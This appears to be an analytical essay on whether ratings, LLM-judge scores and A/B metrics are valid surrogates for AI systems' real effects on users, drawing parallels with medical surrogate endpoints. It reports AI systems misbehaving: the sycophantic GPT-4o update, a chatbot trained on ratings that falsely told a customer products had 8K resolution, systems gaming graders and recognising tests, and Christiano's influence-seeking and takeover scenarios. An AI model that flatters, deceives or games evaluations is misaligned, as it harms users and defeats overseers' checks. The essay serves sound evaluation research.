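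The researcher Carl Shulman also objected, in the comments on Christiano's post, that a slow decline would be unstable. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to undo the manipulation, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose control entirely. In the second half of the post, Christiano describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well too, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Developers could not tell from a good score whether they had such a system.

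In his replies to Shulman, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He has since become much more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent systems under control.

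Christiano's diagnosis has changed less than his forecast. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards a high score rather than real help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also warned that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. This second problem has no equivalent in medicine, because a drug can't detect that it is in a trial.

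These forecasts are one expert's judgment, and they depend on much more than how well ratings predict outcomes. Evidence on that narrower question has to come from cases where someone observed both the ratings and the outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision.

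The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

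OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday staff had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the old version. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a thread on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

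The episode resembles CAST in that the people in charge trusted a favourable marker. But OpenAI has not published any measure of what happened to users, so it is unknown whether they made worse decisions or felt worse a month later. OpenAI's later evidence came from about two days of monitoring, which showed the model behaving in ways the company's own guidelines discourage. Users' approval was therefore a poor guide to the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

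OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers' impressions and allowing problems with a model's behaviour to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These checks should catch the same fault sooner, but they too assess the model's behaviour rather than the outcomes for its users.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured an outcome directly. They studied shopping chatbots, and started from the idea that a customer who rates advice immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out. A chatbot can raise that rating by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic. If customers rate the advice after finding out what they bought, making them too optimistic no longer raises the rating.

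The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on comparisons between conversations. A larger language model played the customers and picked the conversation it preferred. It picked immediately for one version, as in ordinary RLHF, and for the other only after receiving some information about how the purchase had turned out. The researchers call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In simulations with a similar model, training on immediate feedback steadily raised customer satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the products had that resolution.

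The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to each chatbot. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. A participant's "true utility" was −1 if they bought an unsuitable product and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

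| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, but its immediate ratings were as good as the other chatbot's. If the 0.05-point difference in immediate ratings were real, a developer would need an A/B test with about 6,000 people per group to detect it, and would then choose the worse chatbot. The difference in true utility was obvious with 100 people per group (0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.80).

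Among people who used the more honest chatbot, the one trained on hindsight feedback, those who gave higher immediate ratings also made better purchases (P = 0.0005). With 100 people, that implies a modest correlation of about 0.34. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation (P = 0.47). A developer who checked ratings against purchases with the first chatbot, then relied on ratings to judge the second, would have been badly misled. Prentice had the same concern when he tied his definition of a surrogate to the treatments under comparison.

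The "slow" outcome in this experiment arrived minutes later, in the same session. The researchers could calculate it exactly because they had set the requirements and knew every product's features. The outcomes of real advice can rarely be calculated this way, so their training method uses a language model to simulate them. They point out that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome. But a poor simulation can still reward bad advice, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences are harder to simulate. To use the method for a tutoring chatbot, a developer would have to simulate months of learning, and the simulated exam result would be another surrogate.

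### Following users for weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

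Compared with people who used the neutral version, people who used the agreeable version rated their conversations as more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt more understood. But they said they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point measure.

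The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that people liked the agreeable chatbot. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Of the four main outcomes, only the preference for the chatbot over other people clearly differed. There was no detectable effect on how well people felt understood by others, on their intellectual humility or on whether they thought themselves better than average. The researchers also chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreement could do harm, and so the average effect in everyday use may be smaller.

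The result looks like a mild surrogate paradox, because ratings rose and satisfaction with social life fell. To call it one, researchers would also have to show that people who rated their conversations more highly tended to have better social lives.

In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions briefly and chose one to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to think it gave the most useful advice. A developer who chose a version by asking users which they preferred would therefore have picked the agreeable one. Similarly, in a study published in *Science*, agreeable chatbots left users less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but users still preferred them (Stanford, 2026).

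Measuring whether people act on advice, rather than whether they like it, may still not show whether it helps them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. The follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. That is long enough to learn whether someone had a difficult conversation with their boss, but probably too short to learn whether changing jobs was a good idea.

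### Medical scores and medical care

Medicine already has agreed outcomes, which should make medical chatbots easier to judge, but developers often quote scores on licensing exams. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares a set of exam questions with the hospital work they are supposed to represent. Each question contains all the information needed for the answer, and the model replies once. In a hospital, clinicians have to find the information through questions and tests, and they go back and forth with the model before making the decision themselves. A model could therefore score well without being good at finding out what is wrong with a patient.

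A high score can still be informative. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions. The model alone answered about 86% of the questions correctly, and it made the physicians more accurate, so its score correctly indicated a benefit to the people using it. But some physicians followed its wrong answers, a harm that its solo score could not measure. The outcome was whether the physician answered correctly, which was known almost at once, and no patient's health was involved.

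*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, a model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet the model gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and failures to mention a critical diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, at least in part, in 59% of those cases, or about one in 22 of all encounters. A follow-up review found no patients harmed as a result.

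So two quick measures taken in the same clinics gave opposite impressions, and the outcome did not clearly show which was right. Perhaps the harmful advice was usually less dangerous than the reviewers thought, or patients recovered anyway, as many people in primary care do. A missed diagnosis can also take months to cause harm, and CAST showed that a rise in a rare event can go unnoticed without a comparison group.

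### The missing record

Almost no fast measure in AI has been studied in a set of randomised comparisons that each measured both its change and the effect on people's lives months or years later. The SABRE team's estimates were imprecise even with 22 trials of osteoporosis drugs. The experiments on hindsight feedback and agreeable chatbots each provide one or two such comparisons, but one concerns imaginary purchases and the other satisfaction with friends and family, so they can't be combined to show how well a rise in user ratings predicts outcomes in general.

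Trials now under way or recently finished will add some evidence, but few measure long-run outcomes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot for students. Its researchers designed the trial partly because an earlier study had measured the benefit only once, in a laboratory. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the main endpoints are consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. These matter to hospitals and patients but don't show whether anyone got better. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that studies of self-diagnosis and trust in chatbots' advice rely largely on what people say they intend to do.

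One reason is that more important outcomes are harder to attribute to the AI. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that trials must choose between endpoints that clearly result from the AI and endpoints such as mortality, which many other factors influence. Randomisation deals with those other factors, but the trial must then be very large, like trials that count strokes.

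AI systems also change faster than drugs. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the results of a year-long trial would describe a version that no longer existed. The researchers in the hospital trial had to freeze their chatbot before enrolling patients. But AI companies already randomise large numbers of users in A/B tests, which is the expensive part of most medical trials. To obtain paired effects, they would need to contact some of those users months later and find out how they were doing.

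## Testing an AI evaluation as a surrogate

Online platforms such as Netflix and Facebook have run A/B tests for years, and have run some long enough to compare early results with later ones. These records let statisticians test short-term measures much as the SABRE team tested bone density. Since late 2025, a few researchers have applied similar methods to the automatic scores that AI developers rely on.

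### The surrogate index

A single short-term measure rarely captures everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The new experiment records who received the treatment and what happened in the short term. A historical dataset records short-term measures and long-term outcomes for other people, and need not include the treatment at all. From the historical data, researchers estimate

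index(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x]

This is the average long-term outcome T among people with short-term measures s and starting characteristics x. They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. If the experiment was randomised,

predicted effect on T = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Suppose that in past school records, each extra point on a maths test is associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point on a reading test with a 0.2 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

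The prediction is reliable only under three strong assumptions. Treatment must be random, or as good as random among people with the same starting characteristics. Prentice's capture condition must hold for the short-term measures taken together. People with the same short-term measures and starting characteristics must also have the same average long-term outcome in both datasets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. The 2025 version of *The Surrogate Index* proves that the two datasets can never show these assumptions to be false, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

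Advertising shows how the index can fail. If the historical data come from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people who don't want the product, so an index based on clicks would predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people misled by clickbait tend to leave quickly.

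Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters, using the relation between early and late results at three other sites. The predicted effect was close to the real one, and its standard error was 35% smaller because the index excludes later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the training. But all four sites were in the same programme and state, so comparability was more plausible than it would be for a new kind of training.

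### Results from technology companies

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked the index against 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 new versions of its recommendation algorithms with the existing one. For each new version, the researchers used 14 days of data to predict the effect on a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

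Most versions had no significant effect at either point, so high agreement was fairly easy to get. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched on the two-week index, 79% would also have passed at 63 days, and none had a significantly negative effect by then. But the index missed 35% of the versions that passed at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for this, since Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find the same gains and could run up to four times as many. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to test. The first 14 days also make up more than a fifth of the 63-day average, so the index and the outcome it was meant to predict were partly based on the same data.

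*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a longer check, against 18 months of a company's revenue. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from the effects on actual revenue.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, though they often change in size. They named a few exceptions, including aggressive charging in games and changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the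 ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

These exceptions most resemble a chatbot that flatters its users, because people may enjoy both clickbait and flattery at first and value them less later. Reversals may also be more common than the experts think. A platform can find one only by continuing an experiment for months, which few do, and participants said their checks on surrogates often had too little statistical power to detect a failure. But they also thought published examples made reversals seem more common than they are, since a reversal is more interesting than a result that holds up.

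Participants also distrusted surrogates learned from ordinary usage data. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this week and are still using it in six months. An index built from their records would wrongly predict that any trick that raises activity this week will also raise it in six months. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that hidden common causes of this kind lead the index to overestimate long-term effects and can produce the surrogate paradox. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, several methods based on usage data gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign.

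Learning the relation from past experiments, as in a meta-analysis of trials, is safer. Netflix used 123 A/B tests to choose a new short-term measure this way, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). But Sigerson and colleagues point out that few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this for long-term outcomes.

### Calibrating an AI judge

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapted the surrogate index to AI systems. An LLM judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its scores may not mean what the developer assumes. For example, judges often favour long answers whether or not they are better. The method has three steps:

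1. The judge scores every answer from an existing system, and a small random share of the answers also receive a trusted label from a more expensive source.
2. The developer fits a curve, f, that converts the judge's score and the answer's length into an expected label.
3. For each new system, the developer collects perhaps 50 to 200 trusted labels and tests whether the average of (label − f) is zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates or stops quoting quality estimates for that system.

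The last step is to check directly whether the relation carries over to the new system. Users of the original surrogate index have to assume it does, because they have no long-term outcomes for the new treatment.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out anonymous models. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost. Five systems answered every prompt. The researchers calibrated the judge on one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model. The other four were a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an adversarial system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers.

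When they treated the judge's raw scores as if they were GPT-5's labels, the 95% confidence intervals for a system's average quality never contained the true value in 50 repeated runs. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals did. Calibration improved rankings less. Across all the sample sizes they tried, calibrated scores put 94% of pairs of systems in the right order, compared with 91% for raw scores. With all the prompts and labels for only 5% of the answers, calibrated scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer.

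The other three new systems passed the test, and the adversarial one failed. Its labels were on average 0.31 lower than the calibrated scores predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a system designed to be unhelpful is easy to detect. If the labels scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a check with 100 labels would have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 0.06, and many product changes improve quality by less than that. A pass is therefore weak evidence, as it was for Prentice's criterion in small trials. Errors can also cancel out to an average of zero, for instance if the judge overrates answers to one group of users and underrates answers to another. In a separate test on programming tasks, the method did detect that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065, a smaller error than the adversarial system's.

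The more serious limitation is that the trusted labels came from a stronger model. The experiment shows that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either model predicts what happens to people. In principle, a developer could use a long-run human outcome as the label, but checking each new system would require measuring that outcome in people who have used the system. If the outcome takes six months to appear, the developer has to wait six months for the result of each check.

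A judge's scores may also agree well with trusted labels overall and still be little help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge had to pick the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. The judge's scores and the labels were both lower on prompts that tend to get worse answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt.

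*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an outcome that the judges could not see. AI agents made 1,255 attempts to write tests that would detect known software bugs. A good test fails on the faulty code and passes once the real fix is in place, and neither the agents nor the judges had the fix. A new medical marker is useful only if it adds something to what doctors can already measure. The researchers likewise asked whether a judge's score improved predictions of success already based on the attempt's cost and on whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code. Four smaller judges' scores did not clearly improve the predictions. A larger judge's scores raised the chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one by 5 percentage points, but simple counts of the agent's actions, such as how many files it had read, supplied most of the same information.

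### Treating each product change as a trial

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written by a statistician at Spotify, treats the decision to release a change as a question about trial-level association. Each past change, such as a new prompt or a different model, counts as a trial. The offline evaluation gives its effect on the surrogate, and the A/B test gives its effect on the outcome. Prentice's criterion is hard to apply here because the evaluation scores answers to stored tasks and the A/B test measures users, so no single person or task has both measurements.

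Schultzberg's main example is an imaginary customer-service chatbot. The evaluation measures the percentage of stored tickets that the chatbot resolves correctly. The online outcome is the percentage of customers who need no human help and don't contact the company again within seven days. The true effects of the company's 200 past changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the evaluation and 0.3 online. The true R² between the two sets of effects is 0.6.

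The company doesn't see the true effects. Each evaluation has a standard error of 1 point and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3. If the two errors are independent, they leave the covariance between the effects unchanged but increase the variance of each. R² is the squared covariance divided by both variances, so the observed value shrinks:

0.6 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

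A team that calculated R² directly from its records would wrongly conclude that its evaluation was nearly useless. Schultzberg recovers the true value by subtracting the known error variances, a standard correction in meta-analysis.

The corrected figures give a rule for new changes. Past changes raised the evaluation by 0.5 points and the online outcome by 0.05 points on average. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a new change with an observed evaluation gain of x has

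predicted online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of 0.216. Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk that a released change does no good or causes harm. The predicted effect must then be at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points, which requires an evaluation gain of 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the company can drop a change that lowers the evaluation by more than 3.02 points. It runs an A/B test on everything in between. The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect.

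| True R² | Release if the gain exceeds | Released without a test | Dropped without a test | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

So even an evaluation with an R² of 0.6 would replace only a fifth of the company's A/B tests. The table also assumes the company knows the true relation. In simulations with a 5% limit on harmful releases, the rule estimated from 200 past changes exceeded the limit in 13% of cases.

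### How a biased judge reverses a result

Random error shrinks as the evaluation gets larger, but a judge's bias does not. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. The old chatbot replies well to 63% of tickets and the new one to 65%, a real gain of 2.0 points. If the judge treats both versions alike, it passes 58.55% of the old replies and 60.25% of the new ones. The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is slightly too small but has the right sign.

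Now suppose the new version writes in a style that the judge handles less well, so that it recognises only 87% of the good replies:

Old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%

New version: 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%

The real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding more tickets would only make the wrong answer more precise.

The bias can also favour the new version. If the judge correctly rated 93% of its good replies as good, the same gain would look like 3.65 points, enough for release without an A/B test. This is a realistic risk because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, and a developer may use related models as the chatbot and the judge. Schultzberg suggests having people label a sample of replies from both versions to check the judge's accuracy on each.

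### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg also applied the rule to real data from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The corrected R² was 0.023. To release a headline without a test at a 10% risk, Upworthy would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule approved no headlines. The main reason was that clear headlines did not reliably get more clicks. Noise had reduced the observed R² by only about a third.

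This shows that the rule can reject a poor surrogate. It doesn't show that AI evaluations are usually this poor, because Schultzberg deliberately chose one that measured something different from the outcome. It's also unclear which of the two measures a reader should prefer, since a headline can attract clicks by hiding the point of the article.

### Checking after release

A company that uses such a rule stops learning whether the rule works, because it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling evaluation results and releases those with the largest gains without measuring their effect on users. If changes with large gains stop helping users, perhaps because developers have learned to raise the score in ways that don't improve the service, the results of the remaining A/B tests may not change much.

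Partway through Schultzberg's simulation of this, evaluation gains above 2 points began to bring smaller benefits online, and eventually harm. The company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 proposed changes without a test, and 31% of these did no good or caused harm, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

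The remedy is a randomised audit. The company takes a random sample of the changes that the rule has approved and, when it releases each one, keeps the old version for some users. When the company audited 40% of approved changes, it detected the failure in 96% of runs, and harmful releases after the breakdown fell from 59 per run to 23. The audits would use up about a quarter of the A/B tests that the rule had saved. The sample has to be random because a team that picked which changes to audit might choose the ones it already doubted and learn little about the rest.

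Audits serve part of the purpose of confirmatory trials, but they test only a sample of changes, so a harmful change outside the sample can stay in use. Audits are much easier to run than the trials because a company can decide which version each user receives.

A week-long audit can't measure slower effects. For those, a company needs a long-term holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version for months or years. Facebook ran its two-year experiment with quality signals this way, except that the group it set apart received the worse version. A company can also withhold a whole series of changes from a holdout group to measure their combined effect. This would help with updates like the one to GPT-4o, whose parts had each looked beneficial alone, although it would not show which part caused a problem. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run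 long-term experiment, both for finding surrogates and for checking them.

### Whether changes are comparable

The analysis assumes that past changes and the next one come from the same population, which Schultzberg calls its strongest assumption. Mixing different kinds of change can create an association that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose that new models usually raise both the evaluation score and the online outcome, while edits to save money usually lower both. All the changes together will then lie roughly along a line, even if the size of the change in score doesn't predict the change in outcome within either group. In one of Schultzberg's examples, two groups that each have an R² of zero have a combined R² of 0.81.

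In another example, the evaluation predicts the effects of prompt edits well (R² of 0.72) but hardly predicts the effects of model changes (0.02). If a company pooled the two and set a 5% limit on harmful releases, the rate for model changes would be 10.6%. Companies can avoid this by defining the kinds of change in advance and analysing each separately, but each analysis then has fewer past examples. The Upworthy data had only 9 to 27 headlines in each group, too few to tell whether the evaluation worked for any group. A completely new model has no past examples, like the first drug in a new class.

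The company's records may also be biased, because many teams run an A/B test only after a change has passed an informal offline check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, correcting such records for noise in the usual way turns a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 1.0, because the correction removes more variation than the selected data contain. A team could then trust its evaluation completely, when the apparently perfect fit resulted from how it chose which changes to test.

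### Whether the online outcome is the one that matters

In Schultzberg's example, the online outcome is whether a customer comes back within seven days. That is closer to what customers want than an LLM judge's score, but still a short-term measure. A customer who doesn't come back may have given up, or may discover a month later that the advice was wrong. Someone who relies on the evaluation therefore needs evidence that it predicts the online outcome and that the online outcome predicts the long-term one. If each prediction had an R² of 0.6, and the evaluation predicted the long-term outcome only through the online one, the evaluation's R² for the long-term outcome would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

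Longer experiments help with this only if they measure the right thing. Sigerson and colleagues mostly discuss business outcomes, such as revenue or the number of daily users six months later. People often keep using a service because it helps them, so these figures are some evidence of users' welfare. But a chatbot could also raise them by making people dependent on it.

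## What happens when a proxy is pushed harder

The main reason to doubt the comparison between drug trials and AI training is that they use proxies differently. A trial measures a marker in patients who take a drug, and the drug stays the same whatever the marker shows. Training changes an AI system over many thousands of steps, each chosen to raise its score. A score that ranks the system's present answers well may therefore stop doing so as training continues. The closest medical evidence comes from trials that compared strict and looser targets for a marker, with doctors repeatedly adjusting treatment to meet them.

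### Stricter targets for glucose, haemoglobin and blood pressure

The table summarises three such trials. Each pair of figures lists the strict target first, and the hazard ratios compare strict with looser targets.

| | ACCORD | CHOIR | SPRINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk | 1,432 with kidney disease and anaemia | 9,361 with high cardiovascular risk and no diabetes |
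| Marker | HbA1c (blood glucose) | Haemoglobin | Systolic blood pressure |
| Targets | Below 6.0%; 7.0–7.9% | 13.5 g/dL; 11.3 g/dL | Below 120 mm Hg; below 140 mm Hg |
| Main outcome events | 352; 371 | 125; 97 | 243; 319 |
| Hazard ratio, main outcome (95% confidence interval) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89) |
| Hazard ratio, death | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 1.48 (P = 0.07) | 0.73 (0.60 to 0.90) |

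HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, reflects average blood glucose over two or three months. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports that in the ACCORD trial, median HbA1c reached 6.4% within a year under intensive treatment and 7.5% under standard treatment. But 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, about one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively for three and a half years. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment early.

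Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. Severe episodes of low blood glucose were three times as common in the strict group, but few of the deaths were attributable to them, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The commentary in MDedge adds that no particular drug explained the deaths either. In a later analysis, the excess risk appeared only in patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. Adding more and more drugs may have harmed these patients, or they may have been sicker to begin with.

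The low glucose level itself is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths in ACCORD. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people whose strict group also reached a median HbA1c of 6.4%. Deaths in that group were 7% lower than in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in ADVANCE started at 7.2%, compared with 8.1% in ACCORD, so their doctors didn't have to lower it as much.

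In CHOIR, doctors used epoetin alfa, a copy of the hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* (2006) reports that the main outcome, a combination of death, heart attack, stroke and hospital stays for heart failure, was more common in the group with the higher haemoglobin target. Quality of life improved no more in that group than in the other. Teehan and Benz (2011), in *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, note that many patients in the higher-target group never reached the target despite receiving larger doses, so the trial can't separate the effect of more haemoglobin from the effect of more drug. They also describe TREAT, which compared a similar drug with placebo in 4,038 people. The drug spared some patients a blood transfusion but nearly doubled the risk of stroke,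 from 2.6% to 5.0%.

The harm may begin only above a certain haemoglobin target. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used British dialysis records to imitate a trial of several targets. Over eight months, mortality was no higher with a target of 10.5–12.5 g/dL than with 9.5–11.5, but it may have been higher with 12.5–14.5. The comparison was not randomised, but its result agrees with those of the randomised trials.

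SPRINT had the opposite result. Patients in the strict group took an average of 2.8 blood pressure drugs instead of 1.8, and their pressure settled about 15 mm Hg lower. They had more fainting and kidney injury but fewer deaths. The hazard ratios in the trial's *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* were 0.73 for the main outcome and 0.75 for death. *Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg* (Bergmann, Prager and colleagues, 2025) pooled the trials of such targets and also found lower mortality.

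Before these trials, observational studies had linked both lower glucose and lower blood pressure to fewer heart attacks and strokes, even at levels well below the usual targets. Doctors who relied on those links to set lower targets would have been right about blood pressure but, in patients like those in ACCORD, wrong about glucose. Pushing a marker further also takes more drugs or higher doses, which increases any effects that don't act through the marker. AI developers face the same uncertainty, because a score that has guided training well up to some point may not continue to do so.

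Doctors have only a few drugs to push a marker with, but training can select from an enormous number of possible answers. The consequences are easier to see in simple mathematical examples.

### Picking the best of many by a noisy score

Suppose each candidate answer's proxy score is its true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

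The score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. True value and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's true value is about 1.8. That is half its score but still well above the mean. Picking by true value would have given an average of 2.5.

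The result is very different if the error is occasionally enormous. In a Cauchy distribution, half of all errors still lie between −1 and 1, but about one in 300 is above 100. The table gives the average true value of the winner.

| Number of candidates | Normal error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

With Cauchy errors, a little selection helps and a lot is useless. The winner among 100 candidates typically scores about 46, nearly all of it error, and is hardly better than a candidate picked at random. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that the right amount of optimisation depends on whether the error has such "heavy tails". (Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.)

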